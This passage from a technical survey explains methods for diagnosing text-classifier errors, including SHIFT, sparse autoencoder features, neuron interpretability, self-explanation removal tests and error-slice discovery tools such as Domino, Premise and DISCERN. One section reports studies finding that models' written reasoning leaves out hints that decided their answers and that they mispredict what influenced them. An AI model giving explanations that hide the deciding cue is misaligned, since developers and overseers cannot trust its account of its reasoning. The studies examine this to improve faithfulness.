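For the male-associated feature, this gives 0.498 × (−3.0) = −1.49. The sign is right, but the magnitude is about 50% too large because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. Marks and colleagues therefore adapted integrated gradients, using ten points between zero and the feature's actual activation. Averaging over these points gives −0.93 in the example, much closer to the true effect. An estimate is enough to choose which features to inspect, but only switching them off shows whether they caused the error.

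### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues used this approach to repair a classifier, and called the procedure SHIFT. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could predict every training label from gender alone.

They then identified 67 features that they estimated contributed to the classifier's accuracy. For each one, they read the texts on which it was most active and looked at which output words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language, and switched those off. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

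The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. A classifier that ignored gender would therefore match a person's gender about 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
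| 55 features switched off, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Switching off the features cut the error rate from 38.1% to 11.5%. This is strong evidence that gender had caused most of the errors, since the intervention changed the classifier and left the biographies intact. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels from the balanced set. Concept bottleneck probing, an existing method that classifies a text by its similarity to named concepts, did less well.

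A developer could not have told from the training data alone which cue the classifier used. Every biography of a female nurse supported both "women are nurses" and "people who care for patients are nurses", so a list of influential biographies would fit either explanation. Word scores would probably have highlighted "she" and "her", but names and many other words also indicate gender. A single feature can respond to many of these words, so a developer can test them together without deleting much of the text.

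The experiment favoured SHIFT in some ways. The researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew gender-related features were suspect. They also used a very small model and only two professions. *Decoding Dark Matter*, a 2024 study of specialised autoencoders, applied other autoencoders to a Pythia-70M classifier for the same biography task. It still found remainder terms that affected the output but that nobody could interpret.

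### Comparison with simpler methods

If autoencoder features capture the concepts that a model uses, they should be good inputs for a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's activations, on Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used up to 128 autoencoder features, while baselines such as logistic regression used the activations directly.

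For each task, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data, once with feature probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, a feature probe was picked for 14 tasks, but including feature probes slightly lowered average test performance. Including them did not meaningfully improve performance when training texts were scarce or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, feature probes also did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

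A feature's description can mislead. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences that mentioned a living room with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that the feature ranks a matching text above a non-matching one, and guessing gives 0.5. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature was not active on the French phrase for "living room" at all. A developer who trusted the description would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

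SHIFT uses features to find out what an existing classifier relies on, not to build a better one, so these results don't contradict it. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to diagnose problems in datasets, and simple methods were often good enough for that too.

In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature was mostly active on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical did look ungrammatical. The majority vote of three LLMs differed from the gold label on 25% of 1,000 sentences, whereas native speakers who checked the dataset earlier had disagreed with 13% of the labels. Logistic regression on the activations also suggested that some labels were wrong, but on the disputed sentences the single feature matched the LLMs' judgments considerably more often.

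The other dataset contained human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. The researchers found this shortcut through the feature, but then showed that the baseline, a logistic regression probe, could have revealed it too. When they applied the probe to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it was most active on punctuation.

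Features may still have one advantage over an ordinary probe, because they can separate cues that the probe combines into a single score. Public collections of features also provide ready-made descriptions, but some are wrong. For example, a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and word attribution can both produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. In the nurse example, a developer could switch off randomly chosen features that are as active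 as the male-associated one. If this corrected as many errors, the gender explanation would be in doubt.

### Whether single neurons are clear enough

Marks and colleagues planned to repeat SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In the autumn of 2026, researchers at two companies argued that neurons in newer models are much easier to interpret. If so, developers could use neurons instead of an autoencoder, which leaves part of the model's activity unexplained.

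In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

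Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have started with one pattern and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as a single function and whether weak activations are included.

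In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. They gave another model only a neuron's description and asked whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The answers were 95% accurate, although the comparison was with random text, which is usually easy to rule out. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a large Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9%.

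Even when individual neurons are easy to interpret, an explanation may not be short, because many neurons may contribute to one prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Marks and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Pythia-70M's subject-verb agreement. Around 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 features and remainder terms explained most of it.

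Researchers at Anthropic studied what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active on text about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. The neuron contributes the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

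Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning to find the source of behaviours that training had added. To diagnose a fine-tuned encoder's errors, a developer could make the same comparison. The best test would be to switch off neurons that seem irrelevant to the task, as in SHIFT, and see whether wrong predictions become right.

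### The removal test

A customer of a closed LLM cannot inspect features or neurons, but can ask the model which words decided its label. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, check the answer in four steps:

1. Ask the model to classify the text, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers.
2. Ask it to list the words without which nobody could determine the label.
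3. Replace those words with a marker for hidden text.
4. Ask for a classification of the altered text in a new conversation.

If the model now answers "unknown", the list counts as faithful. In a variation called redaction, the model itself hides the words. The researchers also asked the model for counterfactual edits and checked whether these changed its prediction.

They tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of questions about stories, and a task of deciding whether one text implies another. No kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful kind for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on only two of the four tasks, not including film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference,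 so their wording doesn't explain the failures.

These models are old, and the study scored only texts that they had classified correctly. This restriction made sense for edits, because a model asked to make a positive review negative could pass by returning it unchanged if it had already labelled the review negative.

The removal test doesn't have that problem, but it needs a different criterion for errors. Suppose an LLM labels "Slow start, but a superb ending" negative and lists "slow" as the decisive word. With "slow" hidden, it might answer "positive". The original test would count the explanation as unfaithful because the LLM could still choose a label, even though "slow" had caused the error. For a misclassified text, a better criterion is whether hiding the listed words changes the prediction. A developer should also hide the same number of random words for comparison, since a long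 enough list would pass almost any removal test.

A list of words adds little to what attribution already provides, but an LLM can also write a reason, such as that it took "slow" as a judgement on the whole film. This is a claim about how the model combined the words, which neither a word score nor a training example can express. However, the removal test checks only the words, and Madsen and colleagues see no grounds for trusting free-form explanations that such tests cannot verify. A developer can still treat the reason as a hypothesis and test it on edited reviews. If the LLM applies "slow" to the whole film, it should also mislabel "Slow opening credits, but a superb film".

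### Reasons that leave out the deciding cue

If a model's explanation omits a cue that affected its answer, a developer may never think to test for that cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), this reasoning omitted the hint even when the hint had decided the answer.

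Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B whether its answer would change without it. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6%. When the answer did change, the model correctly predicted the new one only 10.3% of the time. Asking a model what influenced it is therefore not a reliable way to find a shortcut, even if the question names the right cue.

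Several groups have since tried to train models to give more faithful explanations. Madsen and colleagues had suggested training a model on one kind of explanation and testing it on another, because improvement on both would be evidence of a general ability. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses their checks to evaluate word lists, redactions and edits.

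### Training models to describe their own computations

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the measured results of experiments on the original model, which they left unchanged. In one task, they ran the original on each question with and without a hint, and the copy had to predict whether the answer changed, and to what. In another, the copy had to predict what would happen if they replaced some of the original's internal activations with those from a different text.

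The table shows how often each explainer was right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The hints were chosen at random from four options, so many of the answers that followed a hint were probably wrong. The trained copy could therefore help explain errors that a misleading cue caused. But it learned about only one type of cue in a fixed format, which is much easier than finding an unknown shortcut in a film review.

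The researchers also trained models to describe autoencoder features in words, which connects the model's own account with its internal activations. An LLM judge scored each description from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference description. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way averaged 76.2 on the original model's features, compared with 40.1 without this training. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5.

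A copy of a model generally described that model better than other models did, even much larger ones. However, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, about as high as the copy. The advantage may therefore come from similar activations, which closely related models share, and does not require a model to have special knowledge of itself.

To find out why descriptions failed, the researchers examined 100 that had received a score of zero:

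| Main source of the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference description was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
| The trained model's description was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge made a mistake | 11% |

In one case, the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference description linked it to technical terms about computing, while the trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. A developer investigating why a classifier mislabels reviews such as "Slow start, but a superb ending" would want to find this kind of feature, but the reference description would have led them to ignore it. SHIFT depends on the same kind of judgement, so a wrong description could lead people to switch off a useful feature or keep a harmful one.

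The analysis covered only descriptions with a score of zero, so it would have missed wrong descriptions that the judge accepted. Scores based on reference descriptions also can't be better than the references. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't use references. One LLM learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to rebuild the vector from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description probably contains much of the same information.

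An accurate description of an activation shows what the model represented, but not whether that affected the label. In the nurse example, the hospital feature had a clear meaning but no effect on the prediction. Li and colleagues therefore advise checking models' descriptions against more rigorous experiments when the stakes are high.

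## Finding groups of errors with a shared cause

A developer with 100 misclassified reviews would benefit more from knowing whether many of the errors share a cause than from explaining each one separately, because one repair might correct all the errors that share it. Unlike CheckList and contrast sets, some methods search a classifier's errors for groups that nobody suggested in advance.

### Error slices

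A slice is a set of texts that share some property, and its error rate is the share of them that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers differ on how high that rate must be for a slice to count as an error slice. Hua, Jin and colleagues, in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, require accuracy within the slice to be below a fixed threshold. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, accept any group whose error rate is above the classifier's overall rate. This requirement is weak, since roughly half of randomly chosen groups would meet it.

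Suppose a sentiment classifier gets 100 of 1,000 reviews wrong, and 80 of the reviews contain a contrast marked by "but", such as "Slow start, but a superb ending".

| Group | Reviews | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast marked by "but" | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| All other reviews | 920 | 68 | 7.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The classifier is more than five times as likely to be wrong on a review in the slice as on one outside it. If it did as well on these 80 reviews as on the others, it would make about 6 errors on them instead of 32, and its overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 92.6%. A slice of five reviews that the classifier always gets wrong has a higher error rate, but fixing those errors would add at most half a percentage point. Developers therefore need to know the size of a slice as well as its error rate.

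### False alarms

If contrasts had nothing to do with the errors, we would expect about 8 errors among the 80 reviews. Chance would almost never produce 32. But a program that searches for slices may try hundreds of groups and report only the worst. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of the groups in which nothing unusual is happening, so if a program tests 500 groups and none of them is real, it will still report about:

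500 × 0.05 = 25 false alarms

Each of these can look convincing. Suppose ten reviews mention airports and the classifier gets four of them wrong. The error rate is 40%, the same as for "but", yet chance alone would produce at least four errors in ten reviews about 1.3% of the time, or in about six of 500 groups of this size. A developer who sees only the airport group might waste a week collecting reviews about airports.

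The developer can correct for this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001. The "but" slice easily passes at this level, and the airport group fails. However, the developer has to know how many groups the program considered, and a clustering program that adjusts its groups to fit the errors selects from a vast number of possible groups without listing them.

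Held-out confirmation works even then. The developer splits the labelled texts into two parts, searches for slices in one, writes down each slice's definition, and measures its error rate in the other. Suppose 10 of the 500 groups really have high error rates, and the search finds all of them along with about 25 false alarms. If the developer tests these 35 groups again at the 5% level on the second part, only one or two of the false alarms should pass. Most of the real slices should pass too if the second part contains enough examples of each. Their error rates will usually be lower than in the first part, because the search tends to pick groups that did badly partly by chance.

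The definition must also work on new texts. "Reviews with a contrast marked by 'but'" applies to new reviews as it stands, but "the 80 reviews in cluster 12" needs a rule for deciding which new reviews belong to the cluster.

### Clustering texts together with their errors

Domino, a method from 2022 that researchers first used mostly on images, looks for texts that are similar and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. It has five steps:

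1. Turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Store the gold label and the classifier's prediction with the vector.
3. Fit a mixture model, which assumes that the texts come from a fixed number of groups, each with its own typical vectors, gold labels and predictions.
4. Assign each text to its most probable group.
5. List the groups with the highest error rates.

The mixture model scores how well a text fits group j by multiplying four quantities:

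size of group j × P(vector | j)^γ × P(gold label | j)^λ₁ × P(prediction | j)^λ₂

The exponents control how much each part matters. Suppose they are all 1, and two groups of equal size both contain reviews that mix praise with criticism. In both groups, 90% of the gold labels are positive. The classifier predicts "negative" for 90% of the reviews in group A and 10% of those in group B. The review "Slow start, but a superb ending" has a positive gold label, but the classifier predicts "negative". Its vector fits both groups equally well, so only the gold label and the prediction affect the comparison. The review scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for group A and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for group B, so it belongs to group A with a probability of 90%. Ordinary clustering, which uses only the vectors, could not separate the two groups.

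If the exponent on the vector is too high, the groups are just topics, with similar accuracy in each. If the exponents on the labels are too high, all the positive reviews misclassified as negative end up together, regardless of topic.

Spotlight, another method from 2022, also relies on learned representations. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups it with Domino as a method that looks for clusters of similar examples on which the model does badly.

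Hua and colleagues developed Edisa, a variant of Domino that replaces the gold label with the distance between that label and the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives a positive review a 0.31 probability of being positive, the distance is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If it misses narrowly, at 0.48, the distance is 0.52. Edisa can therefore separate confident errors from narrow ones.

### A benchmark for slice detection

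To compare these methods on text, Hua and colleagues trained three models on nine classification datasets, including sentiment, grammaticality and toxic comments. They fitted Edisa and Domino on validation texts with gold labels. As a form of held-out confirmation, they then used the resulting slices to flag likely errors in separate test texts, without using the gold labels for those texts. The table shows the share of flagged texts that the classifier had misclassified, averaged over the nine datasets.

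| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.3% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 31.2% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 31.6% |
| ELECTRA | 51.2% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 18.1% |

Both methods did much better than random choice, so some of the slices they found were real. But Domino did slightly worse on average than flagging the classifier's least confident predictions, which requires no clustering. The comparison may be a little unfair to Domino, since the researchers tuned both methods' settings on a single dataset, and Domino's are harder to tune. Some individual results are also very uncertain. On the grammaticality dataset, for example, Edisa flagged only six of ELECTRA's predictions, three of which were wrong.

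Edisa was accurate enough to correct some errors automatically. On a task with two classes, reversing every flagged prediction helps if more than half of them are wrong. Reversing them raised average accuracy by nearly three percentage points for BERT and RoBERTa, but lowered it slightly for ELECTRA. The method also needs a lot of labelled data, and Hua and colleagues recommend a validation set at least twice as large as the test set.

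To help explain the errors, the benchmark is also used to look for linguistic features that are common in each error slice. It covers 38 features, including negation, long sentences and mentions of religion. In the grammaticality dataset, for example, BERT-style classifiers can fail on a series of sentences with a misplaced preposition, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on". A feature counts as an explanation if it is significantly more frequent inside the slice than outside it (p < 0.05).

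This test is too easy to pass. Clustering groups similar texts, so the texts in a slice will usually share some features even if those features have nothing to do with the errors. The paper also mentions no correction for multiple tests, although it scores methods partly on the share of features that pass in at least one slice. If a method returns 30 error slices, and a feature unrelated to any of them has a 2.5% chance of passing in each, the feature has a just over 50% chance of passing in at least one.

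A further test used errors known to share a feature, mixed with an equal number of random texts. On average, Edisa put 59% of these errors into error slices and Domino put 54%. Precision was only about 19% for both, which is puzzling because the target errors made up half of each mixture, so a random group should have done better.

### Word patterns that separate right from wrong predictions

With clustering, the developer has to work out what the texts in each cluster have in common. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduced Premise, a method that searches directly for words that are more common in misclassified texts than in correctly classified ones, or the reverse. Premise uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest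 complete description of the data.

Suppose that we want to tell someone which of the 1,000 reviews contain "but", and that this person already knows which reviews the classifier got wrong. To keep the example simple, only the 80 reviews in the slice contain the word. If we ignore the errors, we have to pick out 80 reviews from 1,000. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k items from n, this takes:

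log₂ C(1000, 80) ≈ 398 bits

Alternatively, we can pick out 32 of the 100 misclassified reviews and 48 of the 900 others:

log₂ C(100, 32) + log₂ C(900, 48) ≈ 87 + 266 = 353 bits

Using the errors saves 45 bits. This means that if "but" were unrelated to the errors, this exact split would occur by chance less than once in 20 trillion cases. For a word that appears in 80 reviews, 8 of them misclassified, the saving is less than 3 bits.

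A pattern also adds bits to the description, which has to include it. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, naming one word takes about 13 bits, and in this example the other parts of the method's encoding add roughly 20 more. The pattern "but" removes more bits than it adds, so Premise keeps it. Counting the added bits also guards against false alarms. Adding 13 bits to name a word has about the same effect as making a significance threshold 10,000 times stricter, so the evidence required rises automatically with the size of the vocabulary.

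There are far too many combinations of words to try them all, so Premise builds its patterns gradually:

1. Start with a description that ignores the errors.
2. Propose single words, pairs of words, and extensions or mergers of the patterns found so far.
3. Discard any candidate that fails a statistical test at the 1% level.
4. Add the candidate that shortens the description most.
5. Repeat until no candidate shortens it further.

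A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" together with "color", "colors" or "colour". Premise takes these alternatives from words with similar vectors, so that different spellings don't split one pattern into several weak ones.

Hedderich and colleagues report that rule-mining methods can find millions of rules in pure noise when they judge each pattern separately. They tested Premise on artificial data with planted patterns, where its F1 score was close to 1 even when errors were rare. Most competing methods did badly once the data had several hundred features.

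On real data, they examined models that answer questions about pictures. Visual7W, which was right on 54% of its multiple-choice questions, failed unusually often on questions containing "how many", "what color" and "left to". The newer LXMERT also had trouble with counting but showed no patterns for colour or position. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023), a later summary of the method, points out that other researchers had already identified the counting problem by hand, which gives the pattern some independent support.

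Some patterns marked questions that the model answered correctly for a poor reason. When a question asked who took the photo, the answer in the dataset was nearly always "photographer". When it asked for the time on a clock, the expected answer was usually a token for an unknown word, because the model's vocabulary was too small to contain the real answer. Visual7W's answers to these questions therefore counted as correct even though they contained no information. An analysis limited to misclassified texts would have missed both problems.

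### Predicting errors from linguistic features

Another approach is to train a second classifier to predict when the original one will be wrong. If it uses features that people can understand, the features that it relies on may show what the errors have in common. Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021), in *Accountable Error Characterization*, did this in three steps:

1. Train a sentiment classifier on film reviews and apply it to 11,664 tweets about airlines. It got 4,655 of them wrong.
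2. Describe each tweet by its grammatical relations, emotional words, named entities, and conversational features such as questions and thanks.
3. Train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from these features whether the sentiment classifier was wrong.

The random forest was tested on 1,862 new tweets, half of which the sentiment classifier had misclassified. Of the 40 tweets that the random forest rated most likely to be errors, 33 were. Of the 40 on which the sentiment classifier was least confident, 30 were errors. The random forest's advantage was not consistent. It found 7 errors in its top 10, against 8 for low confidence, and 38 in its top 50, against 37. Its precision would also be lower in practice, because the sentiment classifier misclassified only 40% of the original tweets. At the same cut-off, 83% precision on the balanced test set corresponds to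 about 76% on ordinary tweets.

Features that predict errors can suggest a cause, which low confidence alone cannot. Times, dates and numbers were among the best predictors of the sentiment classifier's errors. For example, it labelled the tweet "now on hold for 90 minutes" neutral, but the gold label is negative. The classifier was trained on film reviews, which rarely mention waiting on the phone, so it may never have learned that "90 minutes" can be negative.

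However, a high rank means only that a feature helps to predict errors, not that it makes them more likely. "Thanks" also ranked highly, which could mean that the classifier misreads sarcastic thanks or that it does well on grateful tweets. A developer can check by comparing the error rates of tweets with and without the word. The comparison should preferably use new tweets, because in a list of about 100 features, some could seem related to errors by chance.

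### Asking people which errors belong together

Automatic clustering may group texts in ways that mean nothing to people. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) therefore let an annotator decide which texts belong to a group, or slice. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly says that Montreal is further north than London, possibly because Montreal is colder. The program might then suggest another error, in which the model says that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. If the annotator agrees that this is the same kind of mistake, the program adds it to the slice and uses the answer to choose the next suggestion.

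The aim is to use as few answers as possible to learn a rule for recognising members of the slice. The researchers tested this on toxic comments, using categories already in the dataset. They represented each comment by Llama-3.1-8B's activations, either directly or as sparse autoencoder features, and trained a small neural network or a linear classifier to recognise the category. The table shows the best results for comments that readers marked "disagree".

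| Input | Classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Activations | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse features | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than choosing comments at random. In the best case, 2% of the available labels were enough. Sparse features helped the linear classifier but made the neural network less accurate, so they are mainly useful for someone who wants a simple classifier that needs little adjustment. Slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices based on readers' reactions.

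The 85.8% figure is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues do not say how common "disagree" comments were. If 80% of the comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. The figures are also each method's highest test scores, so they are somewhat optimistic. More importantly, the slices were existing categories, and the study doesn't show that a toxicity classifier made unusually many errors on them. The study therefore tests how quickly a program can learn a slice that someone has in mind, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

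### Comparing two models

A developer who replaces one classifier with another may want to know which texts the new one handles worse. BehaviorBox addresses a similar question for two language models that predict the next word. Tjuatja and Neubig represented each word in a large collection of text as a vector that encoded its context, and appended the probabilities that the two models gave the word. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined vectors, kept the features for which the two models' probabilities clearly differed, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe the words that activated each feature.

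The results show that average scores can miss many differences between models. A version of Llama 2 trained for chat was considerably worse overall than the original at predicting text, but it was better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two, particularly in dialogue and some common phrases. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost identical average scores, but comparing them produced more distinguishing features than any other comparison.

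The researchers then checked whether these differences also appeared in text that the models wrote themselves. They predicted which model would produce more of each of eight strings, such as commas and tabs, and six predictions held at the 5% level. If none of the differences were real, fewer than one would hold on average. This is good evidence that the features describe the models and not just the original text collection.

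BehaviorBox has not been tested on classification. To adapt it, a developer could replace the two language models' word probabilities with the probabilities that two classifiers assign to the gold label. The resulting features would show where one classifier does better, but they would not pick out texts that both misclassify with equal confidence.

### Describing a group in words

LLMs can now write the description of an error slice. In Menon and Srivastava's method, DISCERN, two LLMs work together:

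1. Cluster the validation texts by meaning and select the clusters with an error rate above the overall rate.
2. Show the texts in a cluster to one LLM, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Ask another LLM, the evaluator, whether the description fits each text inside and outside the cluster.
4. Accept the description if it fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside.
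5. Otherwise, show the explainer which texts the description fits and ask for a more precise one, up to five times.

The loop is needed because the first description is often too broad. "Film reviews" may fit every text in a cluster of 20 reviews, but it also fits most of the texts outside it. "Reviews that criticise a film's opening and praise its ending" is more useful.

The 20% limit is still generous. Suppose the cluster contains 20 reviews, 8 of them misclassified, and 980 reviews lie outside it. A description could fit 17 reviews inside the cluster, 7 of them errors, and 190 outside it, of which the usual 10% are errors. It would cover 207 reviews with about 26 errors, an error rate of 12.6%. DISCERN would accept the description although the classifier does almost as well on these reviews as on any others. Before relying on a description, a developer should measure the error rate across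 all the texts it fits, preferably on new data.

To test whether the descriptions are useful, Menon and Srivastava had an LLM write new training examples from them. For comparison, they also had it write examples by imitating texts from the cluster and by using the explainer's first, unrefined description. The table shows the accuracy of a small BERT-style classifier before and after they added 1,000 new examples to its training data.

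| Dataset | Before | Imitated texts | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by type (TREC) | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| News by topic (AG News) | 75.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| Tweets about COVID by sentiment | 47.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |

Most of the improvement on TREC and AG News came from having more examples, whether or not a description guided them. The refined descriptions added 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points over imitation, and only the difference on AG News was statistically significant by itself. Accuracy was measured on the validation set that had supplied the clusters, so the gains on new texts may be smaller.

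### ErrorMap and its limits for classification

While DISCERN describes the texts that a classifier gets wrong, ErrorMap, from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, analyzes the wrong answers themselves, in two stages. In the first, an LLM receives a question, the wrong answer, the correct answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against the list, and writes a short label for the first major error. For example, one model was asked to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. It found three ordered solutions in its working but gave only one as its final answer, so the LLM labeled the error "Incomplete solution set".

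In the second stage, an LLM groups these labels into categories, revises the categories as it sees more labels, and assigns each error to a category. It can then divide each category in the same way.

The researchers applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories of error. The most common were leaving out something the question required (15.6%), misunderstanding the instructions (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). On three benchmarks that are supposed to test difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors, such as miscounts and incomplete answers, had little to do with reasoning.

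The validation relies mainly on another LLM as a judge. This judge accepted about 91% of the explanations of individual errors and preferred the assigned category to a randomly chosen alternative 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both tests are fairly easy, because accepting a plausible explanation takes less understanding than finding the right one, and a random alternative is often obviously wrong.

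Results were weaker in a more demanding check, in which the researchers reworded the instructions for the first stage and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. In 45 cases one label covered part of the other, in 30 the two differed only in how specific they were, and in 25 they described different errors. The overall list of categories was more stable. The researchers reproduced most of it with reworded instructions and a larger sample, but only about half with a smaller sample and a smaller model. ErrorMap is therefore better at showing which kinds of error are common than at diagnosing the error in a single answer.

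A more serious obstacle for text classification is that a classifier that returns only "negative" gives ErrorMap nothing to compare with a correct solution. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that ErrorMap cannot analyse a model that doesn't explain its answers, and they left such tasks out of ErrorAtlas. This excludes fine-tuned encoders. A developer who uses an LLM as a classifier could ask it to write out its reasoning before the label, but as the experiments with hints showed, this reasoning may omit whatever decided the answer. The fault ErrorMap finds in the written reasoning may therefore not be the cause of the wrong label.

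### When a description amounts to a cause

Even a slice that passes every statistical test may have a misleading description. Suppose that the classifier behind the 1,000 predictions, like the constructed one, adds up word weights and gives "but" a weight of 0. The developer looks through the 920 reviews outside the slice and finds 100 that mix praise with criticism without using "but":

| Group | Reviews | Errors | Error rate |
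|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed opinions with "but" | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Mixed opinions without "but" | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Everything else | 820 | 30 | 3.7% |

The error rate is almost the same with and without "but", so "mixed opinions" describes the errors better. It covers 70 of the 100 errors, compared with 32 for "but". Premise would have had difficulty finding this description because no particular word marks a mixed opinion.

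The developer can confirm this by editing the reviews. Replacing "but" with a full stop would change no prediction, while removing the criticism and keeping the praise would correct many of the errors. These edits don't show whether the training data or the classifier's design causes the errors, so the developer could also retrain the same classifier on more mixed reviews. If the error rate in the slice stays high even with plenty of suitable examples, the design is the more likely cause.

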